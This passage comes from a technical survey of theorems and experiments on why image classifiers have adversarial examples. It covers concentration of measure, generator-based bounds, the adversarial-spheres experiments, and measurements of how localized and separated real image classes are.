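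*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a stronger reply. It calls a classifier with a "don't know" option robust on an image at distance ε if the classifier labels the image correctly and, for every input within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. Refusing the original image counts as an error, so a classifier cannot succeed by refusing everything.

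Tramèr converts any such classifier into one that labels every input. If the original classifier refuses an input, the new one searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the original accepts, and copies that label. Suppose that the original is robust at distance ε on a natural image, and an attacker moves that image by at most ε/2. The search will succeed, because the natural image itself is within range. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the natural image, so the copied label is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every image where the original was robust at ε.

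The search may take impossibly long, but the theorem for the cube also covers slow classifiers, so we can combine the two results. For U = 1,000, at most 1% of a class can be safe at a distance of 1.71 under any classifier that labels everything, provided that the class region fills at most half of the cube. If the constructed classifier meets this condition, at most 1% of the class can be safe at a distance of 3.42 under the original classifier, even if we count every refusal of an altered image as a success for the classifier. A "don't know" option therefore at most doubles the distance. It helps a great deal only when the classes are so tightly packed that the theorem already gave no useful bound.

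Tramèr used the construction to check 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples. The claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one method's claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Tramèr concludes that such claims deserve suspicion, and stronger attacks later broke several of the methods.

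Abstaining can help more against a different kind of attacker. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can move an image any distance, but only in a random direction. The movement takes place in the space of features that a network computes in its second-to-last layer, rather than in the cube. If the classifier must label every point in this feature space, at least one class has nearly all of its examples vulnerable in almost half of all directions. The proof takes a huge ball around the origin, in which at least one label fills no more than half of the volume, so changing the boundary to protect one class exposes another.

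With a "don't know" option, the classifier can copy the label of the nearest training example if that example is close enough and abstain otherwise. The attacker then has to hit a small ball around an example of another class. If the balls are small compared with the distance between classes, the chance that a random line hits one falls exponentially with the number of feature dimensions. High dimension helps the defender here because the attacker cannot choose the direction, whereas in the cube theorem the attacker can choose any direction but can move only a limited distance.

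### Images from a smooth generator

The cube theorem relies on U to connect volume with natural images. Fawzi and colleagues avoid this step by assuming that natural images come from a generator, a function g that turns a latent vector (a list of d independent, normally distributed random numbers) into an image. The measure of a class region is then the probability that a generated image falls in it, so natural images are typical by construction and the region's volume in the cube no longer matters.

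The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, where L is a constant. Take all latent vectors whose images get a label other than i, and expand this set by η/L. The Gaussian isoperimetric theorem gives a lower bound on the measure of the expansion. Every latent vector in the expansion is within η/L of one whose image has another label, so the two images are at most η apart. Adding up over all labels, the share of generated images that lie within η of a generated image with a different label is at least

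the sum over all labels i of F(aᵢ + η/L) − F(aᵢ),

where F(aᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives a generated image a label other than i.

If no label has a probability above one half, this share is at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2), or 83% for η = 2L. To judge whether 2L is small, the paper scales the images so that their typical length equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of the length of a typical image for d = 100, and 2% for d = 10,000. The relative size of the change therefore depends on the latent dimension d, and not directly on the number of pixels.

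The bound also tightens as the number of labels grows. The table, calculated from the formula for L = 1 and d = 100, gives the distance at which the bound guarantees a different label for half of the images.

| Number of equally likely labels | Distance | Share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 2.0% |

With 1,000 labels, the images with other labels have a combined probability of 99.9%, so hardly any image can be far from all of them.

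The shape of the boundaries also matters. With two equally likely labels, the formula is exact if a flat boundary separates them in latent space and the image always moves by exactly L times the latent distance. With this flat boundary and d = 100, only 4% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of the other label. If the classifier instead divides latent space into a checkerboard of unit cubes with alternating labels, more than 99% are. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier should have flat boundaries in latent space, which may correspond to strongly curved boundaries in the space of images.

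The argument depends on L being much smaller than √d. If every cat image is at least a distance D from every dog image, a continuous generator that produces both must also produce images in between, because latent space has no gaps. The full theorem therefore also allows discontinuous generators, which can jump from one class to the other. But the bound then includes the size of the jump, so it never falls below D. This theorem, too, may therefore fail to guarantee small adversarial perturbations when the classes are well separated.

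Since the theorem holds for any way of labelling images, it also holds for human vision. The paper concludes that either small changes can fool people as well, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can produce the distribution of natural images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends the argument to generators that receive a class label along with the latent vector and only need to be smooth locally. It gives an upper limit on *intrinsic robustness*, the best robustness that any classifier from a stated family can reach on a given distribution. For classifiers that make some errors, this limit depends mainly on the permitted change divided by the local smoothness constant.

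### Staying among generated images

In this theorem, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues define an image's in-distribution robustness as the size of the smallest such change that alters its label. An ordinary attacker may also use images that the generator never produces, and the smallest change that alters the label is then the unconstrained robustness. This cannot be larger than the in-distribution robustness, so the theorem's upper limit applies to it too.

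A better limit for unconstrained attacks could be at most twice as tight. Any classifier can be modified to replace its input with the nearest generated image and then label that image, which does not change its accuracy on generated images. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance r to a point x′. Since x is a generated image at distance r from x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most r from x′, and therefore at most 2r from x. To change the modified classifier's label, the attacker therefore has to move x by at least half of x's in-distribution robustness.

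The paper tests its bound on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, it trains a generator with d = 100, estimates the generator's smoothness from 100 random latent vectors and attacks several networks. The table gives the size of change that is enough to alter the classification of a quarter of the images, as a share of the typical length of a latent vector or an image.

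| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | In latent space | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, upper limit for any classifier | | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, upper limit for any classifier | | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
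| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In latent space, the networks come within a factor of 2.4 to 6.4 of the limit, so the isoperimetric theorem describes them fairly well there. For images the gap is much wider. An unconstrained change 500 times smaller than the limit is enough to alter the standard Wide ResNet's label. The gap is still a factor of 50 for the last network in the table, which had adversarial training, meaning that it also learned from adversarial examples. The authors suspect that part of the gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness.

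Another part comes from leaving the set of generated images. For the standard Wide ResNet, the unconstrained change is about 30 times smaller than the in-distribution one, although the nearest-image construction shows that a factor of 2 is always achievable. Adversarial training made the unconstrained change ten times larger but the in-distribution change only 1.4 times larger. Most of ordinary networks' fragility on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to lie outside the generated images, where the theorem adds little and would allow a classifier far more robust than any tested.

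### Some wrong label is near

Both proofs combine all other labels into one set and expand it. They show that some point of this set is near, which applies only to untargeted attacks. Shamir and colleagues' first objection was right about this.

The distance to a wrong label can depend heavily on which label the attacker chooses. Suppose that a classifier has ten equally likely labels, 0 to 9, and assigns them in order by the first latent number alone, from the lowest tenth of its values to the highest. An image in the middle of the lowest tenth gets the label 0. Moving its latent vector by 0.36 changes the label to 1, but label 9 is 2.93 away, eight times as far. Adding more labels brings the nearest wrong label closer, which helps untargeted attacks, but leaves less probability for each label that a targeted attack might aim for. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem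 to a chosen label by adding a premise about the volume of that label's region.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that one change can fool two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on at most 5% of generated images and no label is too common, a single change of length 2L alters both labels for at least 73% of images. The two classifiers need not make the same mistake, so one might label a cat "guacamole" and the other "fire engine".

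Neither theorem requires the new label to be wrong for the altered image. Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, under which the nearby image labeled "dog" may really show a dog.

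## The argument from small error rates

A second form of the argument expands the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels, rather than the set of all points with another label. This ensures that the nearby point is mislabelled. If the classifier makes even a few errors, and the inputs come from a space with strong concentration, then most correctly labelled inputs lie close to a mislabelled one.

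### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task where the true label is always known. (The paper is usually cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.) Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on, and it could do this perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the origin.

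They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

They then searched for errors by starting at a random point, taking small steps that increased the network's loss, and moving the point back onto its sphere after every step. The true label therefore never changed, and the altered point was as natural an input as the original. On the inner sphere, the search found an error at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

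On this task the errors lie within the set of natural inputs, although some researchers had proposed that adversarial examples lie outside it and had built defences on that idea.

High dimension matters. In two dimensions, the same network made no errors after training on only 100 points. Below 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though it may have missed some. The average distance was about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and 0.18 in 500.

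### A bound for every model

Write μ for the error rate on the inner sphere, n for the number of dimensions and d for the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if the model is right at least half of the time, d is at most of the order of

F⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where F is again the normal distribution function. The bound depends on the model only through μ.

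The proof uses the fact that, of all regions with a given measure on the sphere, a cap grows slowest when expanded by a fixed distance. A cap therefore keeps random points farthest away on average, so it is enough to calculate the distance for a cap. In high dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap with measure μ starts at a height of about F⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, even errors packed as tightly as possible around one pole extend down to a height of 0.10.

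The table gives the bound for 500 dimensions.

| Error rate | Largest average distance to an error | Share of typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 16% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 | 29% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million, a factor of 100,000, only slightly more than doubles the distance.

To see how close real networks come to this limit, the team trained 60 of them, using four random starts for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the largest that the bound allows. A few networks seemed slightly better than the bound, which can happen because the search does not always find the nearest error. These networks were therefore about as robust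 as their error rates allowed, so on this task a model can become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

The inequality also applies to the correctly labelled points, because they form a large set too. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, about 96% of the errors lie within 0.045 of a correctly labelled point. The paper concludes that, on this task, adversarial examples have no special property that could reveal tampering.

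### How a network can be almost perfect

The bound explains why errors are near if there are any. It does not explain why a network trained on 50 million points should make errors on such an easy task. For that, Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler network whose boundary between the two labels is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, the network computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

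and answers "inner" if the sum is below 1 and "outer" if it is above 1. It is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1.

Suppose that half of the coefficients are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. At a random point of the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network answers correctly. On the outer sphere the sum is close to 0.8 × 1.69, or 1.35, and the network again answers correctly. For an error on the inner sphere, more than five sixths of the point's squared length must fall on the coordinates with coefficient 1.1. A random point meets this condition with a probability below 10⁻³⁰, but an attacker can make a typical point meet it by moving the point only 0.36.

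When trained on an unlimited supply of points, the simpler network reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With only one million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper reports 325 wrong coefficients in one place, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and 394 in another, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

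Training also failed to preserve a perfect solution. When it started from one, the average loss kept falling but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which wrong coefficients hardly affect as long as they balance out.

### Any concentrated space

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to every space with a concentration function α. Let ε be the classifier's error rate, measured by the distribution that the inputs come from. Their theorem has two parts:

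1. If ε is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
2. A further distance b₂ then leaves at most a share α(b₂) of inputs without an error in range.

The first part is the head-start argument for small sets, applied to the error region, and the second follows from the definition of α.

In a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most C₁ exp(−C₂b²n), so the two distances are

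b₁ = √(ln(C₁/ε)/(C₂n)) and b₂ = √(ln(C₁/γ)/(C₂n)),

where γ is the share of inputs that may stay safe. (The error rate has to exceed α(b₁), so strictly the attacker needs slightly more than b₁.) The paper prints a smaller total, a single root over both logarithms, but its proof yields the sum of the two roots.

Both distances shrink as 1/√n on a scale where two random inputs are about one unit apart. If distance is instead the number of changed coordinates, the distance between two random inputs is proportional to n, and the attacker's budget is proportional to √n.

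For inputs whose coordinates are independent, whatever the distribution of each, the paper uses Talagrand's inequality to show that changing √(n · ln(1/(εγ))) coordinates is enough to reach an error from all but a share γ of inputs, where n is the number of coordinates and ε is the error rate. With ε = 1% and γ = 1%, that is 169 of 3,072 coordinates (5.5%), or 1,178 of 150,528 (0.8%). Lowering the error rate to 0.01% raises these numbers to 207 and 1,443. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so these figures do not apply directly to natural images.

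Known normal Lévy families also include spheres, cubes and balls with uniform distributions, Gaussian space, and the group of rotations. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that most "natural" spaces may belong to such a family, but leave open whether photographs do. Their constants are worse than those from an exact isoperimetric inequality, but their approach also covers spaces where nobody knows which sets grow slowest.

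The error rate may fall as n grows. If it falls no faster than some power of 1/n, the distance increases only by a factor of about √(ln n) and still becomes negligible relative to the distance between two random inputs. Only an exponentially small error rate can prevent this.

The theorem proves that a nearby error exists, but not how to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later gave attacks that run in polynomial time when the error rate is at least one over some polynomial in n. Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply concentration to training sets. An attacker who replaces roughly √m of m training examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a given failure of the trained classifier almost certain, if that failure already had a small chance of happening.

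### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose, for example, that the inputs have n independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with standard deviation σ. Among sets of equal probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a given distance, so α(b) = 1 − F(b/σ), where F is the standard normal distribution function.

A normal variable lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean with a probability of 1%, so an error rate of 1% exceeds α(b) once b is greater than 2.33σ. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within twice that distance. If the error rate is 0.01%, at least half of all inputs lie within 3.72σ of an error.

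Two random inputs are about σ√(2n) apart, which is 78σ for a 32×32 colour image and 549σ for a 224×224 one.

| Error rate | Half of inputs | 99% of inputs | First distance as a share of typical, 32×32 | First distance as a share of typical, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.65σ | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 6.05σ | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 7.08σ | 6.1% | 0.9% |

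These distances are exact for a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate is unusually high. For an error region of any other shape, the same share of inputs lies at least as close to an error. Doubling the distance of 2.33σ requires cutting the error rate about 6,000-fold, from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. The same conversion from error rate to distance holds for Gaussian noise around a single image, with the error rate measured under that noise.

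### One class at a time

The general theorem assumes that all inputs come from one concentrated space, but inputs from several classes may not form one. If the classes are far apart, like the two distant balls, a classifier could make all its errors on dogs, and every cat would be far from any error. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each sphere separately.

In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2018) turned this into a general assumption about each class distribution. The conference version calls the result a "generalized no free lunch theorem". Dohmatob expands the same set as Shafahi and colleagues, all inputs that the classifier gives a label other than k, but measures it by the distribution of class k instead of by volume. The set's size is then the classifier's error rate on class k, so the theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors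 on that class.

The distribution of class k, written P, must satisfy an inequality due to Talagrand. For every other distribution Q with a density relative to P,

W(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2 · KL(Q, P)).

Here W is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn P into Q, and KL is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, a measure of how strongly Q differs from P. The constant σ represents the natural noise level of the class. The inequality implies that if KL is only moderately large, Q cannot be far from P in the distance W.

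To prove this, let B be the set of inputs with a wrong label, and let C be the set of inputs farther than r from B. We restrict P to B and, separately, to C.

1. Restricting P to a set of probability p gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/p). By Talagrand's inequality, it lies within σ√(2 ln(1/p)) of P.
2. Every point of C is more than r from every point of B, so the two restricted distributions are at least r apart.
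3. The route from one to the other through P cannot be shorter than r, so r ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/P(B))) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(C))).

P(B) is the error rate on the class, and P(C) is the share of its inputs that are safe at distance r. With an error rate of 1%, the first term is 3.03σ, and half of the inputs can be safe only if r is at most 4.21σ. With an error rate of 0.01%, the first term is 4.29σ and the limit on r is 5.47σ. These limits are looser than the exact values for a Gaussian class, 2.33σ and 3.72σ, but they hold for many more distributions.

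The inequality holds, for example, if the logarithm of the class density curves downwards everywhere at least as strongly as that of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. It also holds for uniform distributions on spheres and for the output of a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs. Dohmatob therefore describes the results on concentric spheres, cubes and generators as special cases.

A class can satisfy the inequality with a σ too large to be useful. For a Gaussian class, σ is at least the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. One example is a class of uniformly grey 32×32 images that differ only in brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every coordinate. All 3,072 coordinates vary together, so σ is 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9. If a classifier errs only on the brightest 1% of these images, half of the images are at least 32 units from an error, which is more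 than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points of the cube.

The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset also vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used the direction of greatest variation to construct a half-space that contains 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A network with adversarial training had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0, although searching for errors may overestimate such distances. So on MNIST the error rate alone does not explain why the ordinary network is so fragile, and a network can become much more robust without making fewer errors.

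Dohmatob supports the theorem with an experiment on MNIST. As the permitted change to each pixel grows, the network's accuracy falls slowly from 98% and then drops steeply to chance. The experiment includes no estimate of σ for the digits, so the shape of the curve is only weak evidence. The experiment also measures attacks by the largest change to any pixel (L∞), and the paper claims that a change of about σ/√n times the usual factor is enough under this measure. This claim is wrong, because if a classifier errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ, an attacker has to change that coordinate by the full amount, however many others change.

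### Compared with the argument from how a classifier divides the space

The argument from errors does not require a class region of a particular size. In the cat-and-dog example, classifier A's cat region is too large for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to apply to cat photographs. The argument from errors can still cover these photographs if classifier A mislabels some of them and their distribution is concentrated.

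The argument does not guarantee adversarial examples for a classifier that makes no errors. The perfect network on the two spheres is such a classifier, and it has no adversarial examples on either sphere. Its prediction must still change somewhere in the gap between them. If the boundary runs halfway, moving a point of the inner sphere outwards by 0.15 changes the prediction, so the network fails under the prediction-change definition. But the task does not define a true label for points in the gap.

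Testing cannot establish that a classifier falls under this exception. A test on 20 million points would almost certainly miss an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet in 500 dimensions that rate means the average distance to an error is at most 0.41. This is rarely a concern for image classifiers, because their error rates are large enough to measure easily. The networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, for example, mislabelled at least 3.9% of the images. Whether the argument applies to image classifiers therefore depends mainly on how concentrated natural images are.

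Its conclusion again covers only untargeted attacks, because the error region combines all mistakes. An image of a cat that is close to this region is not necessarily close to an image that the classifier labels "guacamole". Dohmatob calls the extension to a chosen label trivial, because the proof works for any set B. But the error rate in the formula then becomes the rate at which the classifier gives cats that one label, which may be far below its total error rate or even zero.

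## The assumption that classes are spread out

Shamir and colleagues' second objection was that explanations by concentration of measure must assume that every class has a large measure. The cube theorem has one premise about the volume of the class region and another about the class distribution, and the objection is right only about the latter.

The class region may fill *at most* half of the cube, which holds for every class except possibly one, and a smaller region only strengthens the guarantee. If "large measure" means the volume of the class region, the objection therefore has the theorem backwards. (For targeted attacks, the region of the chosen label must not be too small.)

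The class distribution must have a density that never exceeds some number U, and here size does matter. A change with an MSE of γ has a Euclidean length of √(nγ), so the theorem's guarantee is

1 − U · exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ)).

If U stays fixed as n grows, the subtracted term vanishes for every γ. If U grows exponentially, as exp(λn), the exponent becomes n(λ − πγ), and the theorem guarantees nothing unless γ exceeds about λ/π. Shafahi and colleagues list an exponentially large U among the ways to avoid their theorem's conclusion. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on how fast U grows for real classes.

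### Localized classes

A class distribution is localized if nearly all of its probability lies in an exponentially small volume. More exactly, some set S must contain at least 1 − b of the class's probability and have a volume of at most C · exp(−an), where C is a constant and a is positive. The average density inside S is then at least (1 − b) · exp(an)/C, and U is at least as large as that average. Even with a = 0.01, C = 1 and b near 0, U is at least about 2 × 10¹³ for 32×32 colour images and 10⁶⁵⁴ for 224×224 ones.

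The definition comes from *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023), which calls such distributions "concentrated". The term can be confusing, because the uniform distribution on the cube has strong concentration of measure but is not localized.

Their first theorem states that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. The theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, far enough from its edge that no permitted change moves them outside it. A classifier is robust if it fails on at most a share δ of inputs, where it fails on an input if it mislabels that input or any point within ε of it.

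1. The overall failure rate is an average over the classes, so for at least one class k it is at most δ.
2. Let A be the class region of k. An input of class k is safe only if it lies in the core of A, the set of points whose surroundings up to a distance ε belong entirely to A. The core therefore contains a share of at least 1 − δ of class k.
3. Expanding the core by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of expanded sets, then limits the volume of the core to (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A.

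For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1 (about 7% of the distance between two random points of the ball), nearly the whole class must fit into a fraction 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its class region. For ε = 0.01, the fraction is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If all classes are equally common, every class must be localized, though with a larger share of exceptions.

The result is weak when the class region is huge. Pal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every picture "dog" in a dataset where 95% of the pictures show dogs. This classifier is quite robust, but its dog region is the whole ball, so the theorem reduces to the assumption that the data lie away from the ball's edge.

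The contrapositive of the cube theorem gives a similar conclusion. If nearly all of a class is safe at an MSE of γ, and its region fills at most half of the cube, then nearly all of the class lies in a safe set with a volume of at most about exp(−πnγ), so the class is localized at a rate of at least πγ. For an MSE of 10⁻⁴ this rate is only 0.0003, so the requirement is mild.

Pal and colleagues use their theorem to reconcile the impossibility proofs with human vision. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so a robust classifier for natural images seems to exist, and natural images must then be localized.

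### When a robust classifier exists

Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could be localized in the same small set, and then no classifier could tell them apart. The second theorem of Pal and colleagues therefore adds a condition on the distance between classes. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share s of class k may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, some classifier fails on at most a share δ + s of inputs when each input can be perturbed by up to ε.

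The proof constructs a classifier that gives the label k to every point that is within ε of Sₖ and not within ε of any other class's set. The remaining points can have any label. If an input of class k lies in Sₖ and is more than 2ε from all the other sets, then after a move of at most ε it is still within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so its label remains k.

This proof uses only the separation between the sets, not their volume. In high dimensions, that separation forces the sets to be small, because two large sets cannot be far apart. In the cube, for example, two sets of volume 1/1,000 each are never more than 2.5 units apart.

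An example on the sphere shows why the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for such a class. Class 1 lies within 0.1 radians of a point P, and its distance from P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. A flat cut at a distance of 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly, and a change of 0.05 is enough to move half of class 1 across the cut, whatever the dimension. For a class spread evenly over a sphere with 3,072 coordinates, the theorem guarantees that at least 98.7% of points are mislabelled or vulnerable to a change of that size. Class 2 in the example is almost completely safe, because nearly all of its points are about 90 degrees from P.

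### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They searched for the closest pair of images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate (L∞). One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

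| Dataset | Closest pair, test and training images | Closest pair, training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

In every row, the distance is more than twice the usual attack size. The table leaves out three exceptions among SVHN's 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet are three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

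If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible example classifies every natural image correctly, even after a change of size up to r. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle on these datasets. They measured only sampled images, so the full distributions could contain closer pairs, but they argue that such pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

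These distances are large enough for attacks limited in L∞, but they give only a weak lower bound on Euclidean distance. Pal and colleagues later checked the Euclidean separation of the CIFAR-10 test images. They kept the images farthest from their nearest neighbours and computed how the separation between classes depends on the share kept. They caution that this establishes a robust classifier only for an artificial distribution consisting of the test images themselves.

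Pal and colleagues also argue from perception that the classes must be separated, since a small change to a picture of a dog does not turn it into a picture of a cat. This seems right for changes that people cannot see. It supports the claim that a robust classifier exists, but gives no way to find one.

Trained networks are far less robust than the separation between classes allows. Yang and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and it resisted attacks of size 0.031 on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Their best result on test images was 52%, from another robust training method combined with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The robustness these networks learned on the training images did not generalize well to new images.

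*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier may exist without being learnable from data. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm always finds a perfectly accurate one, but accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Pal and colleagues do construct a classifier with guaranteed robustness for classes that lie near separate, flat, low-dimensional subspaces, and they test it on MNIST. They acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

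### How small the classes are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used three datasets to estimate how strongly real image classes are localized. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, and Food-30 has photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has pictures from ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each picture.

For each class, they drew a box around its images. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of images varies most, then second most, and so on. The sides of the box follow these directions, and the length of each side is the difference between the largest and smallest value in that direction. This usually gives a much smaller box than one with sides along the axes of the cube. The estimated rate of localization is

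λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

exp(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, where the cube has sides of length 1. The table gives the average λ of the classes and the λ of a box around images from all classes.

| Images in the box | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, one class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
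| Food-30, one class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, one class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the mean side length falls from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. The volume would shrink exponentially with n even if λ were fixed, and here λ also rises.

Most of the localization is common to all classes of a dataset. At 96×96, the box around all the seed photographs has a λ of 2.31, and restricting it to one kind of seed adds only 0.60. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in any photograph tend to have similar values, and more so at higher resolution. But the localization specific to one class also grows with resolution in all three datasets.

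A serious weakness of the method is that a box in n dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than n images. A 96×96 image has 27,648 coordinates, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. The researchers therefore made about 100 altered copies of each seed photograph to reach 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution.

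With barely more images than dimensions, the sample looks too flat in some directions, which makes λ too high. For independent images from a Gaussian distribution, we estimate that this error would add about 0.03 to λ at 32×32 and 0.4 at 96×96, far less than the measured rise of 2.1 for the seeds. But copies of 300 photographs are not independent, so the real error could be much larger. The shape of the box causes an error in the opposite direction, because a class may fill only a tiny part of it.

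### An empty guarantee

If a class lies inside its box, its U is at least exp(λn), and the cube theorem doesn't guarantee adversarial examples below an MSE of about λ/π. For the average seed class, this threshold is 0.25 at 32×32 and 0.93 at 96×96. For comparison, the MSE is about 1/6 between two random points of the cube and 1 between an all-black and an all-white image. Under the theorem, these classes could therefore be safe even from changes larger than the distance between two random points. Real attacks succeed at an MSE of 10⁻⁴ and below.

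The gap is so wide that errors in λ hardly matter. For 96×96 images, the theorem guarantees something at an MSE of 10⁻⁴ only if λ is below about 0.0004, which means the sides of the box must average more than 99.96% of the length of the cube's. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report no value below 2.09 for any class at this size, which is more than 5,000 times as high.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that images might lie on a low-dimensional surface within the cube, which would make U infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every coordinate, which makes U finite, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. This does not help much in practice. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 in either direction ensures only that U is at most (1/0.06)ⁿ, or a λ of 2.8, and the theorem still requires an MSE of about 0.9.

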